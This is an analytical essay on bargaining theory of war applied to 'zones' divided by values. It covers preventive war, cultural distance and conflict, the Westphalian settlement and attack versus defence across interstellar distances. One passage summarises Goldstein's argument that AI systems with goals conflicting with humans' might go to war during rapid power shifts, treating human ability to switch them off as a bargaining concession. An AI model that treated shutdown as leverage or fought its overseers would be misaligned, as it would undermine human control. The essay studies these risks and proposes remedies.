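A shift in power can cause a commitment problem even when surprise brings no advantage. A side that expects to become weaker may start a preventive war while its chances of winning are still good. A simple numerical example can illustrate Fearon's model of such a war and Powell's more general version.

Suppose the two zones are dividing a stream of output that continues indefinitely, and the whole stream is worth 1. Each zone values the next period's output at 90% of this period's (a discount factor of 0.9), so today's output is worth 0.1 and everything after it 0.9. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes the whole stream. A would win with probability 0.7 today, but only 0.3 from tomorrow on.

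If A attacks now, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Today B can give A at most all of today's output, which is worth 0.1. From tomorrow B will be strong enough to dictate terms and will offer A just enough to prevent a war, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 of the remaining output. Peace is therefore worth at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 to A, so A attacks.

B would promise A more, since a permanent split giving A anything between 0.6 and 0.8 would be better for both sides than war today. But A knows that B will have no reason to keep that promise tomorrow.

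Peace can last through only a small fall in A's chance of winning. If A's chance of winning tomorrow is q, A stays peaceful when 0.1 + 0.9 × (q − 0.1) is at least 0.6, so q must be at least about 0.656. A drop from 70% to 65% in one period would start a war.

These figures rest on Fearon's assumption that the rising side takes everything it can get. Powell asks how much the rising side could credibly promise if it were as generous as possible. B will not keep a promise that leaves it worse off than fighting, and from tomorrow fighting would give B 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. B can therefore credibly promise A at most 0.4 of the later output.

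| Terms from tomorrow on | A's share of later output | Most that peace is worth to A | Lowest chance tomorrow at which A keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| B takes all it can | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.656 |
| B concedes all it credibly can | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.456 |

A attacks in both cases. But with generous terms, peace could survive a fall to about 46%, so the outcome depends a good deal on how the stronger side will bargain.

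Powell's general rule compares how much the rising side's payoff from fighting increases from one period to the next, after discounting, with how much peace saves. Here B's payoff from war rises from 0.2 today to 0.6 tomorrow. Tomorrow's payoff is worth 0.54 after discounting, so the increase is 0.34. Peace today saves only the 0.2 that a war would waste. Because the increase is larger than the saving, B can't credibly offer enough to prevent war.

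Neither zone in the example is greedy or misinformed. The declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. Fearon stresses that it need not expect an invasion, because war will still be costly for its rival. For a zone founded to protect a way of life, the peace terms might include changes to that way of life. How bad the terms would be depends partly on how far apart the two zones' values are.

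The shift can also happen inside one zone. Powell describes a ruling faction that is more likely to keep power if it wins a war. Suppose the faction takes nine-tenths of its zone's wealth while it rules and a tenth if it loses power. It has an even chance of staying in power in peacetime, and a 95% chance after a victory. The zone has an even chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of everything. The faction will then demand at least about 69% of the disputed territory, but the neighbour will concede at most 60%. No deal satisfies both, even though the zone as a whole would gain from one. Powell also describes how a zone might attack to escape the expense of deterring its neighbour forever.

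### Growth alone

The balance of power between zones can shift without anyone choosing to build weapons. Suppose two zones begin with equal resources and grow at 3% and 2% a year. After a century, the faster-growing zone has about 2.65 times as much as the other ((1.03/1.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.65). If each zone's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined resources, the faster-growing zone's chance has risen from 50% to about 73%.

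If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, as before, an equal division stays within the bargaining range for about 42 years. By then the faster-growing zone has one and a half times its neighbour's resources and a 60% chance of winning, so it can expect as much from war as from the half it already has. After a century it would not settle for less than about 63%, even if both zones have kept every term of the original agreement.

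The slower zone can foresee this shift. Its chance of winning falls by only about a quarter of a percentage point in the first year, which an impatient zone would accept but a very patient one might not. If the faster zone always takes the best terms it can get, the slower one does better to attack immediately whenever it discounts the future by less than about 0.4% a year. Krainin (2015) similarly concluded that slow but persistent shifts in power can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. Moorhouse and MacAskill expected groups that care about the distant future as much as the present to gain little from trade with one another. Those groups would also have the most to fear from a neighbour's faster growth.

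These numbers are based on the assumption that military strength rises with resources. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, a zone with a quarter of the resources might be safe for a very long time. Growth may also slow as each zone uses up the matter and energy within its borders, although zones of different sizes would then level off at different strengths.

Power could shift much faster between humans and AI systems. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans. He expects large shifts because AI capabilities rise predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may help improve their successors. Some compromises would also change the balance. Letting humans switch the systems off would weaken the systems in later bargaining, while letting the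 systems improve themselves would strengthen them. Goldstein limits the argument to systems of roughly human-level power, since a vastly stronger one would risk little by fighting. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* applies the same model to states racing to build superintelligence, and warns that a rival might attack before the leader succeeds.

### The historical evidence

Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious, even about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans once Russia was stronger. But German leaders also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia. Fearon thinks the preventive motive made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

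The theory is difficult to test statistically because it concerns what leaders expected, while historical data mostly record how strong states were at the time. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) addresses this by using a statistical model to forecast each state's future power. It finds that when one state in a pair has a rising expected chance of winning a future war, the other becomes more likely to start a war against it. This is good evidence that expected shifts matter, but war can still be unlikely even when its probability rises.

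*Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) extends an earlier test by Lemke to study pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992. It finds evidence that higher interest rates on government debt make war more likely. In its model, the most dangerous shifts in power are unlikely but extreme. If that holds for zones, a small chance that a neighbour will make a decisive breakthrough could be more dangerous than steady growth that everyone expects.

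Other scholars doubt that shifting power often leads to war. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) observes that such shifts had led to war only some of the time. It reports that authoritarian leaders of declining states had preferred preventive war, but that no democracy had ever started one. That finding predates the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the US government defended as a way to remove a future threat. Even if the pattern has held, it offers limited reassurance about zones, because many of them might not want to be democracies.

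Kim and Morrow argue that when everyone can foresee a shift, the declining side makes concessions as its rival grows, so grievances do not build up into a major war. They also see no special danger when the rising state draws level, because a foreseeable shift should lead to new demands whether it takes the rising state to 70%, 100% or 130% of the other's strength. Their argument fits gradual change well, but in the worked example one period's concessions cannot make up for the collapse in A's position.

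A more basic criticism is that states choose whether to build up their power. According to *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, peace prevails when rivals can see a state's investments perfectly, because the state will not make an investment that would cause a large, rapid shift in power if its rivals would attack before it took effect. War becomes possible when investments can be hidden. A state may then hope to finish building up its strength before its rivals notice, and the rivals may attack on suspicion alone, sometimes hitting states that were not arming. Zones light years apart would find it hard to detect each other's investments in time, because news of a building programme would take years to reach them.

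*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions, a commitment or information problem, are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that predicting which dispute will end in war is like predicting a coin toss. Overall, the evidence suggests that expected shifts in power make war more likely without making it likely in any given decade. This is less reassuring for zones meant to last millions of years, because even a small risk adds up if it never disappears.

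### Testing the remedies

Payments alone cannot prevent the war in the worked example, because the calculation already gives A all of today's output. B would have to hand over enough of the sources of its future strength, such as weapons, industry or territory, that A's chance of winning tomorrow was at least 0.656. Fearon finds a precedent in the European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to allow its rivals gains of their own, so that they had less reason to attack it. The practice shows that rivals can sometimes trade power itself, but they have to judge which assets matter in a war.

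Buffer territory can help keep the peace if it increases the losses both sides would suffer in an attack, because the more they would lose by fighting, the more settlements they would both prefer to war. But giving a neighbour a buffer also makes that neighbour stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected the Soviet Union to use its better position to demand more, and the Winter War followed. Powell, building on a later model of Fearon's, shows that the danger comes from sudden jumps in a side's chance of winning a war. If a region is ceded in small pieces that each change that chance only slightly, the parties can keep adjusting the border without fighting, but ceding a single fortress or mountain pass may change it sharply. In Powell's version of the model, if war destroys a fifth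 of everything, one transfer would have to shift the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

Slower growth is more promising. In the worked example, A's chance falls from 70% to 30% in a single period and war follows. If the same fall takes seven periods, A can be better off at peace throughout, even if B insists on harsh terms at the end. B has to give A nearly all the output in the meantime, but still does better than it would by fighting at the start. Goldstein's proposal to cap the growth of AI capabilities relies on the same logic. The rising side might break its promise to respect a cap. But if the other side can detect a breach early, it can attack while it is still strong, and that threat gives the rising side a reason to comply.

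A third party could solve the problem by enforcing a permanent split that gives A any share between 0.6 and 0.8. The third party must still be able to overrule B after B has grown stronger, so its power has to keep pace with that of the strongest zone. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a more limited institution for AI systems that are too opaque to check one another. They might jointly build an arbiter with far more computing power, which would judge whether their commitments were genuine and leave punishment to others. This arbiter would also have to keep growing as its subjects did. In the worked example, it would need to establish more than B's current sincerity, because B could be sincere now and still have reason to change its mind later. The two sides could avoid renegotiation by merging into a single agent with an agreed compromise between their values,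 but they would then no longer exist as separate zones.

Zones could instead agree that their shares will change with their power. In the growth example, this removes the faster zone's reason to attack, because it would receive about 73% after a century without fighting. A would still attack in the worked example, where future terms already depend on future strength and A attacks to avoid those terms. An adjustable division therefore suits slow changes between zones that are not too patient. It also rewards whatever makes a zone powerful. A group that chose a quiet life without rapid growth would gradually lose its territory, even if its neighbours never attacked.

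## Whether distance between values causes war

A shift in power can cause a war even between two zones that want exactly the same things. Many people, though, would expect groups to fight because they disagree about how to live. If they are right, dividing the world by values is dangerous, because it turns moral disagreements into disagreements between armed neighbours. Different values could give zones more to quarrel about and make them fear and misread each other. But zones with similar values may have to compete for the same things.

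### Fear of a rival system

Governments have often used force to change another country's form of government. *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions* (Owen, 2002) counts 198 cases between 1555 and 2000, a little less than one every two years. Owen's later book, which starts in 1510, examines more than 200, according to the University of Virginia (2010). The cases cluster in three periods, which roughly match the struggles of Catholics against Protestants, of monarchists against republicans, and among communists, fascists and liberal democrats. Very different kinds of states intervened, and they usually promoted their own institutions.

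Governments that intervened to suppress a rival ideology in a neighbouring country did so partly from conviction and partly for their own safety. Owen's *The Ideas-Power Nexus* explains that this could make a government more secure at home and protect its influence over the neighbour. The targets tended to be unstable already, which suggests that interveners were reacting more to a revolution or civil war whose outcome was uncertain than to the existence of a different regime. A count of interventions also leaves out neighbours with different systems that left each other alone.

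Governments with opposed ideologies sometimes ally against a common danger. Haas (2021) argues in *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* that whether they do depends on how vulnerable each is to ideological change at home and on the nature of their differences. He had earlier argued, from the history of the great powers between 1789 and 1989, that the further apart two governments are ideologically, the more each sees the other as a threat. Leaders expect a government with an opposing ideology to turn hostile eventually, and they worry that its success will encourage their own opponents. In 1939 Britain and France tried and failed to negotiate a pact with the Soviet Union against Germany. Two years later Britain and the Soviet Union were allies, though their ideologies were no closer. By Haas's reasoning, a zone that was unsure of its members' loyalty would have the most to fear from an attractive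 neighbour.

### What the records of disputes show

The best-known claim that culture causes war comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington. He argued in the 1990s that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilisations, such as the Western, Islamic and Orthodox. Researchers have tested this with lists of militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full-scale war.

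Gartzke and Gleditsch (2006) point out in *Identity and Conflict* that examples of clashes between civilisations prove little without a baseline. Between 1950 and 2001, 63% of disputes were between states from different civilisations. But 84% of all pairs of states come from different civilisations, so those pairs had fewer disputes than one would expect by chance. They had a dispute in 0.40% of the years observed, compared with 1.21% for pairs from the same civilisation.

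Much of that gap could come from geography, because similar states are often neighbours. Gartzke and Gleditsch therefore estimated the effects of language, ethnicity and religion while holding borders, distance, trade and other factors constant, using about 470,000 observations, each covering one pair of states in one year. Converted into odds, their estimates look like this:

| Feature of a pair of states | Odds of a new dispute in a given year, multiplied by |
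|---|---|
| At least one major power | 8.1 |
| Shared border or narrow sea crossing | 7.7 |
| Same main language | 1.5 |
| Same largest ethnic group | 1.4 |
| Same main religion | 0.7 |
| Both fully democratic, rather than one fully autocratic | 0.4 |

States that share a language or ethnicity tend to have more disputes with each other, and states that share a religion tend to have fewer, but all three effects are small compared with the effect of sharing a border. Pairs of Christian states had fewer disputes than mixed pairs, while pairs of Muslim states and pairs of Buddhist states had more. The difference for Christian pairs disappears once the model includes how similarly the two states vote at the United Nations, a measure of shared preferences that Gartzke introduced in 1998. A one-point rise on this index, which runs from −1 to 1, cuts the odds of a dispute by about two-thirds. This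 suggests that what governments want from each other matters more than their cultural heritage, though a quarrel between two states could also change how they vote.

For neighbouring states with different main religions after 1992, the model predicts a 1.5% chance of a dispute each year. The chance rises to 5.6% if the largest group in one state is also the second-largest in the other. Dividing people into zones could create the same risk if many members of one zone's main group were left living in the neighbouring zone.

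Other tests of Huntington's thesis disagree, partly over which years should count. *Clash of Civilizations, or Realism and Liberalism Déjà Vu?* (Russett, Oneal and Cox, 2000) found that states from different civilisations were no more likely than others to have disputes between 1950 and 1992, after accounting for borders, alliances, relative power, democracy and trade. Huntington replied in *Try Again* (2000) that the Cold War took up well over 90% of those years, while his thesis was about what came afterwards. Henderson and Tucker studied wars from 1816 to 1992 in *Clear and Present Strangers* (2001). They found that states of similar civilisations fought each other more before 1946, and that there was no significant link afterwards. Their data covered only four years after the Cold War, which is too short a period to settle the matter.

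Later work has not settled the question either. Oneal and Russett (2004), in *À la recherche de la paix dans un monde d'après-guerre froide*, again concluded that knowing two states' civilisations does not help predict violence between them. But Gokmen (2019), in *Clash of civilizations demystified*, found more conflict between civilisations before and after the Cold War, and argued that ideology and the superpower blocs had suppressed it during that war. In Gokmen's results for the recent period, language mattered more than religion. Gartzke and Gleditsch found little sign of the clash that most worried Huntington. In their model, a neighbouring Muslim and Christian state had a 1.3% yearly chance of a dispute after 1992, the same as two Christian states and less than half the chance for two Muslim ones.

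### Ancestry, surveys and opposite answers

Civilisations are crude categories, so some economists have used continuous measures of difference. In *War and Relatedness*, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2013) used genetic distance, based on genes that have no known effect on behaviour and change at random. The genetic distance between two populations therefore shows roughly how long ago they separated. Populations that separated recently should also have more similar customs and tastes, because parents pass these on. Spolaore and Wacziarg cite a study in which genetically closer European populations gave more similar answers to 430 survey questions about norms and values.

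The sample has about 13,000 pairs of countries, of which 5.6% had a serious militarised conflict between 1816 and 2001. More than half of the pairs that went to war were in the most closely related quarter of the sample. Without controls, an increase of one standard deviation in genetic distance goes with a 69% lower chance of conflict. Accounting for borders, distance, access to the same sea and similar factors shrinks the difference to 24%, so geography explains about two-thirds of the raw association. The remaining effect would lower a 5.6% chance of conflict to about 4.3%. It also appears within Europe, where geography separates countries much less, and in the years after the Cold War.

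Bove and Gokmen reached the opposite conclusion in *Cultural Distance and Interstate Conflicts* (2017). They compared languages feature by feature and used two sets of surveys to measure differences in values. On all five measures, culturally distant states had more disputes between 1950 and 2000. The effects ranged from about 10% to 129% of the average risk, although one was not statistically significant. Most of the results held when they used Gartzke and Gleditsch's controls instead of their own. Cultural distance had no effect on whether a dispute escalated.

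The two sets of percentages are not directly comparable, because Bove and Gokmen report the effect of a one-unit change on each scale. For their main language measure, one unit is the difference between identical languages and languages with nothing in common. Rescaled to one standard deviation, the 65% effect becomes roughly 13%, which is smaller than the opposite effect Spolaore and Wacziarg found. The 129% effect uses the World Values Survey, the measure closest to the differences that would separate zones, and is still about 44% after rescaling. But it is based on only 4,568 observations, compared with about 200,000 for language, and Bove and Gokmen advise caution.

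Two states can be close on one measure, such as ancestry, and far apart on another, such as language or surveyed values. This may explain some of the disagreement between studies. The evidence is too mixed to support a general rule that different cultures fight more, or that they fight less.

### Similar governments

The evidence on political institutions is stronger. In *The Kantian Peace*, Oneal and Russett (1999) found that democracy, trade and shared membership of international organisations each made disputes less likely between 1885 and 1992. Spolaore and Wacziarg found that the effects of trade and democracy remained after controlling for common ancestry. Imai and Lo (2021) calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to explain the whole association between democracy and peace.

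Researchers still disagree about why democracies keep the peace with one another. If elections and open debate restrain leaders, zones with very different values could stay at peace by all being democratic. But Gartzke argued in 1998 that much of the effect came from similar preferences. Suzanne Werner, who studied disputes from 1816 to 1985, likewise linked peace to political similarity in general, arguing that similar governments have less reason to object to each other's institutions. If they are right, peace might be weaker between democratic zones that want very different things.

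### Rival goods and shared policies

Similarity can cause conflict or prevent it, depending on what is at stake. Spolaore and Wacziarg illustrate this with two people in a room. If there is one chicken sandwich and one ham sandwich, people with the same taste may fight over the same one, while people with different tastes are both happy. A sandwich is a rival good, which only one side can have. If there is one television that both must watch, people with the same taste agree on the programme, while people with different tastes fight for the remote control. The choice of programme is a shared policy, which binds everyone.

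In their model of rival goods, one state holds a prize, another can challenge for it, and the holder can fight or give it up. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to a state that likes its type and 60 to one that does not. Each side has an even chance of winning and loses 40 by fighting, whether or not it wins. A state that likes the prize expects 50 − 40 = 10 from war, so it will fight. A state that doesn't like it expects 30 − 40 = −10, so it will yield or leave the prize alone. War therefore happens only when both states like the type of prize in dispute. With two equally common types, that is half the time if the states always have identical tastes and a quarter of the time if their tastes are independent.

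Real populations fall somewhere in between because they share ancestors. If a population has an 80% chance of keeping its parent population's taste, two populations that have just split from a common parent will agree 68% of the time, and two that share only a grandparent will agree 56% of the time. The model then gives a 34% chance of war for the first pair and 28% for the second.

The result reverses when a single decision binds both sides. Each side then stands to gain the difference between the value it places on its own choice and the value it places on the other's, so if that difference is zero, neither has a reason to fight. Suppose a side values its own choice at 100 and the other's at 60. Control is worth 40 to it, and an even chance of winning gives an expected gain of 20, which is less than the 40 it would lose by fighting. If it instead finds the other's choice abhorrent and values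 it at −100, control is worth 200, and the expected gain of 100 justifies the war. *The Political Economy of Heterogeneity and Conflict* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2017) sets out both cases in one framework.

This fits much of the evidence. States have mostly fought over land, cities and resources, while groups within a state must live under the same laws, and Spolaore and Wacziarg cite research that links linguistic polarisation to civil conflict over public goods. But they also found that related countries had more disputes that were not about territory, a category that includes attempts to change another state's government or policies. This is hard to square with the theory, under which similarity should make such disputes less likely. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2016), in the published version of *War and Relatedness*, suggest a second mechanism, that rulers prefer to conquer people similar to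 their own because such people will disagree less about how the enlarged state should be run. This might explain some of the result. The theory also does not fully explain Bove and Gokmen's results, since both teams studied the late twentieth century but found opposite effects.

The number of groups matters as well as their tastes. *Multiple Threats to Peace* (Ray 2010) assumes that everyone is fully informed and keeps every promise, which removes the obstacles to a bargain discussed earlier. Even so, peace can be impossible when many groups could each fight the rest of society for a divisible prize. Members of a small group would each get a large share if they won, so they fight hard. If the cost of fighting rises with the square of effort and war destroys none of the prize, a group with 10% of the population can expect a war to yield about 16% of the prize, after subtracting the cost of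 fighting. Society could offer any one such group enough to prevent a war, but ten of them would together need 156% of the prize. When the prize is a policy, small groups lose this advantage, because each member gains the same from victory whatever the group's size.

Ray's result is a reason not to pool all resources and divide them again whenever a group complains. Zones with secure resources of their own would be less exposed to this problem. Ray also accepts that some policies may be impossible to offset with payments. In his example, perhaps no payment could compensate Muslims for the conversion of India into a Hindu state.

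### Augsburg and Westphalia

The closest historical case of a division by values began in the Holy Roman Empire, a union of several hundred territories under an elected emperor. After decades of conflict between Catholics and Lutherans, the Peace of Augsburg (1555) let each prince choose one of the two faiths for his territory. Subjects who did not share his faith could sell their property and move away.

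The settlement prevented a general religious war in the Empire for 63 years, but it had no good rule for change. A prince who converted could take his whole territory with him, and the Palatinate switched between Lutheranism and Calvinism several times in a few decades, although the peace did not recognise Calvinism. The settlement also handled Church lands badly. Protestants could keep what they had taken by 1552, but a Catholic bishop who converted was supposed to give up his office and his territory. The Lutherans never accepted this last clause, which the emperor's brother Ferdinand had added on his own authority.

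The archbishop of Cologne was one of the seven electors who chose the emperor, and three of the others were Protestant. When Archbishop Gebhard Truchsess von Waldburg became a Protestant in 1582 and tried to keep his lands, he threatened to give Protestants a majority. Bavarian and Spanish troops drove him out in a war that began in 1583. Separate religions had not removed disputes over rival goods such as Cologne, which only one side could hold, or over decisions that affected the whole Empire, such as the choice of emperor.

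The Thirty Years War began in 1618 with a Protestant revolt in Bohemia. In 1629 Emperor Ferdinand II ordered Protestants to return all the Church lands they had taken since 1552, which alarmed even princes who had stayed loyal to him. But religion did not decide every alliance. Lutheran Saxony helped the emperor against the Bohemian rebels, and Catholic France paid Lutheran Sweden to fight the emperor before joining the war itself. The French feared the Habsburgs, the Catholic dynasty that ruled Spain and Austria, more than they feared Protestantism.

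The Peace of Westphalia (1648) restored Church property and rights of public worship in most of the Empire to what they had been on 1 January 1624. The date was a compromise, since an earlier one would have favoured the Protestants and a later one the Catholics. A ruler could still convert but could no longer make the territory follow. When the Elector of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to gain the Polish crown, Saxony stayed Lutheran. The treaty also recognised Calvinism. On religious questions, Catholics and Protestants in the Empire's assembly now had to meet separately and reach an agreement, so neither side could outvote the other.

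These rules lasted, with many disputes, until the Empire ended in 1806. Its members still went to war with each other, and Prussia and Austria fought repeatedly over Silesia, a rich province that both wanted. The rules also protected worship only where it had been practised on a fixed date, and in 1731 the Archbishop of Salzburg expelled some 20,000 Protestants whose worship had no such protection. The settlement had outside support from the Empire's courts and from France and Sweden, which guaranteed the treaty. It is therefore good evidence that clear rules can make religious difference much less dangerous, but weaker evidence that they can do so without anyone to enforce them.

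### Zones that share no territory

Zones far apart in space would avoid some of these problems. They would have no common elections, and few people would live just across a border from a government that spoke for them. They would also lack the contested frontiers that make neighbours much more likely to fight. A ruler's interest in conquering similar people would matter less if an attacker wanted only matter and energy, not people to govern.

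Competition for resources and the danger from shifting power would both remain. Different tastes reduce competition only if they lead groups to want different things, as with the two sandwiches. Zones with unlimited wants would compete for the same stars, even if they planned to use them in very different ways.

A zone might fear a rival system even when it is physically far away, because ideas can travel wherever signals can. It might worry about a popular rival that could never invade it. Over long distances, each side would also be judging the other by old news, so misunderstandings would take longer to correct.

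Moral objections can motivate conflict over greater distances than other disagreements can. Forethought notes that very different moral views can make coercion or conflict more likely, citing the American Mormons, whose church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the federal government. Governments have also applied such pressure outside their own territory, as when Britain pressed many countries overseas to abolish the slave trade. A group that objects to slavery or suffering wherever it happens treats another zone's internal rules as a shared policy, even if the two never meet. Neither separate territory nor a generous share of resources removes that reason to intervene, though distance may mean that intervening would take far too many resources.

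## Attack and defence from neighbouring planets to neighbouring galaxies

A zone that hates its neighbour's way of life or wants its neighbour's stars still needs a way to attack. Political scientists call the relative difficulty of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, treat it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A higher ratio means a greater advantage for the defender. At a ratio of 20, an attacker must spend 20 times as much as the defender.

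The ratio affects both whether an attack can succeed and whether the attacker gains from it. Suppose a zone spends a tenth of its resources on defence and the ratio is 20. Conquering the zone then takes twice its total resources. A neighbour with more than twice the zone's resources could conquer it, but would use up more than it captured.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether anyone can measure such a ratio. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, reports that critics consider it inherently unmeasurable, and that some researchers prefer more concrete indicators, such as an attacker's casualties per unit of territory. Scholars also dispute whether to count only technology or to include geography, diplomacy and domestic politics. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, says that people often confuse the offence-defence balance with one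 side's strength. If Germany did well in the 1930s because it alone had worked out how to use tanks, that changed the balance of power, but it doesn't show that tanks favour attackers once everyone knows how to use them.

The link between the offence-defence balance and war is also uncertain. A statistical test in *Offense-defense theory* casts doubt on whether shifts in the balance have an important effect on how often states fight. The high rate of conflict between neighbours fits the theory, because distance favours defence. But Fearon found that European wars were rarer between 1815 and 1914 than between 1648 and 1789, even though offence was stronger in the later period. He suggests that decisive wars put rulers' power at risk, whereas strong defences let them fight at the edges of their territory in relative safety, so zones that nobody could conquer might still fight many small wars.

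### Two galaxies at war

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge analysed a war between two civilisations, one controlling all of the Milky Way and the other all of Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Rob Wiblin of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours presented the analysis in a 2026 video. Both civilisations have every useful technology that known physics allows, and nothing travels faster than light. Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would have a large advantage. Several of the figures need correcting, so this section examines the weapons one at a time.

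Lasers give no warning, because the first light to reach the target is the attack itself. Wiblin describes a galaxy's worth of lasers delivering 10³⁵ watts, about the output of 260 million Suns, to a single planet. This would destroy the Earth in about two milliseconds, rather than the few microseconds he states, because pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2.2 × 10³² joules.

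Focusing the beam is a bigger problem. Diffraction spreads every beam, and the radius of the central spot is about 1.22 λL/D, where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the aperture, which can be an array of many emitters. For visible light (500 nanometres) and a spot 200 km wide in Andromeda, D must be about 1.4 × 10¹¹ metres, almost the distance from the Earth to the Sun (one astronomical unit, or AU). If the spot's width is measured only across the part with at least half the peak brightness, D falls to about 0.4 AU.

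An online critique of Millidge, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, attributes to him apertures of about 1,000 km, which are more than 100,000 times too narrow for a spot that small. But the critique's own figure of 100 to 1,000 AU is at least a hundred times too wide. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) also overstates how much beams spread. It calculates that a beam from a 1 km laser would be three light years wide when it reached the next galaxy, and concludes that beams are useless at this range. The correct width is about 200 AU, which makes the beam a million times more intense than it would be at three light years wide.

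Lasers therefore remain dangerous. A swarm of solar collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be 2 AU across, so a civilisation that builds such swarms could make a large enough aperture, although it might struggle to keep the emitters in step to within a fraction of a wavelength. The beam would not need a sharp focus. If 1,000 km arrays could somehow emit 10³⁵ watts between them, the spot would be about 29 million km wide, and the Earth would still absorb enough energy to come apart in three or four hours. Another objection in the critique is that nobody could synchronise lasers across a galaxy during a battle, because signals would take too long. That delay rules out quick changes of target, but an attacker could schedule a strike on fixed targets 100,000 years in advance, and separate arrays could hit the same place without acting as one giant lens.

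The age of the attacker's information protects the defender. Light from the target takes 2.5 million years to reach the attacker, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to reach the target. A habitat that changes its speed by one metre per second could be about 1,000 AU from its predicted position after those five million years. Stars and planets are much easier to predict, so Wiblin recommends that defenders take the hydrogen out of their stars and spread it among billions of habitats on random courses, each with enough fuel for billions of years. The critique points out that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. That heat makes them visible, but an attacker would still see only where they were 2.5 million years earlier. The critique's objection to another of Millidge's ideas, sheltering behind a black hole, is more convincing, because a black hole's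 gravity can focus light on the region behind it.

Projectiles can steer, so they can hit moving habitats. Each kilogram travelling at 90% of the speed of light (0.9c) carries about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, equivalent to 28 megatons of TNT, and the attacker must supply at least that much energy at launch. A projectile at this speed takes about 2.78 million years to cross from Andromeda, so it arrives about 278,000 years after the light from its launch, although Wiblin gives 250,000 years. At 0.99c, this warning time falls to about 25,000 years.

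A defender gets the longest warning by seeing the launch. If the attacker hides the launch, the warning depends on how far away the projectile is when the defender first detects it. A projectile approaching at 0.9c arrives after its light by one-ninth of the light's travel time. The defender therefore has 111 years of warning if the projectile is first seen at a distance of 1,000 light years, and less than seven minutes if it is first seen at one light hour.

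The defender only needs to make a projectile miss, not destroy it. A sideways push of three millimetres per second, applied when the projectile is a light year away, moves it 100 km off course by the time it arrives. With seven minutes left, the same deflection takes about 250 metres per second. Early detection therefore matters much more than powerful weapons. Breaking a projectile up at the last moment may not help, because the fragments carry the same energy. The defender must also blind the projectile or exhaust its fuel so that it can't steer back on course.

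The critique disputes that deflecting a projectile takes little energy. It estimates that pushing a million-tonne projectile aside would take about 10²⁰ joules. But the projectile itself carries about 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, so even on this estimate launching it takes about a million times as much energy as deflecting it. Defenders would lose much of that advantage to missed shots and to watching empty space, but it is so large that they would be unlikely to lose all of it.

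Invasion fleets have to slow down. Wiblin says that carrying the means to brake roughly doubles what a fleet must take with it, but this estimate is too low. To stop from 0.9c, even a perfect rocket that emits pure light must start braking with more than four times the mass it delivers. A rocket whose exhaust travels at 0.1c would need about 2.5 million times the delivered mass. Magnetic sails avoid this by dragging against the thin gas between galaxies, but the critique notes that they would give off visible radiation. Slower ships need much less fuel but take much longer. At 0.1c the crossing takes 25 million years, and the defenders could have up to 22.5 million years of warning. The fleet would then have to fight a civilisation with all its industry close at hand.

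*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* describes self-replicating probes as the strongest weapon, because they would build their arms from the target's own resources. A million probes that each made ten copies every 5,000 years would become 10¹⁷ in 55,000 years. One missed probe could start the process again, so the defender would have to intercept every one. Such probes are a serious threat to an empty or poorly watched galaxy. In a settled one, other people would already own the raw materials and would notice anyone mining them. The probes would also have to survive the journey. The article estimates that cosmic rays would flip each bit of unprotected memory about eight times, on average, during a 25-million-year flight.

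Millidge's conclusion still holds after these corrections, at least for a civilisation that has dispersed and watches its surroundings. It depends on the attacker's information being old and on deflection being easy, and none of the errors changes either. The case is much weaker for anyone who wants to stay on a planet.

### Shorter distances

The same calculations give very different results at shorter range. Interplanetary distances vary, so the last row uses 1 AU.

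| Distance | Age of the attacker's information when a laser hits | Drift in that time after a 1 m/s change of speed | Warning of a 0.9c projectile seen at launch | Aperture for a 200 km laser spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 1,000 AU | 278,000 years | 1 AU |
| Neighbouring stars, 4 light years | 8 years | 250,000 km | 5 months | 230 km |
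| Neighbouring planets, 1 AU | 17 minutes | 1 km | 55 seconds | 0.9 metres |

It would be hard to accelerate a projectile to 0.9c between two planets, so the 55-second figure is only for comparison. Slower weapons would give more warning, but the laser figures apply without adjustment.

Between neighbouring stars, slight changes of course no longer protect a habitat. An attacker could widen the beam to 500,000 km to cover everywhere the habitat might have drifted, and the Sun's entire output, spread over that area, would still be more than a million times as intense as sunlight on Earth. Habitats could still defend themselves by moving, but they would have to keep changing speed by a kilometre per second, a thousand times as much as in those slight changes. The attacker would then have to spread the beam over so large an area that it would be only slightly brighter than sunlight. Millidge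 thinks attack and defence are much more evenly matched at this range, with the defender keeping a small advantage.

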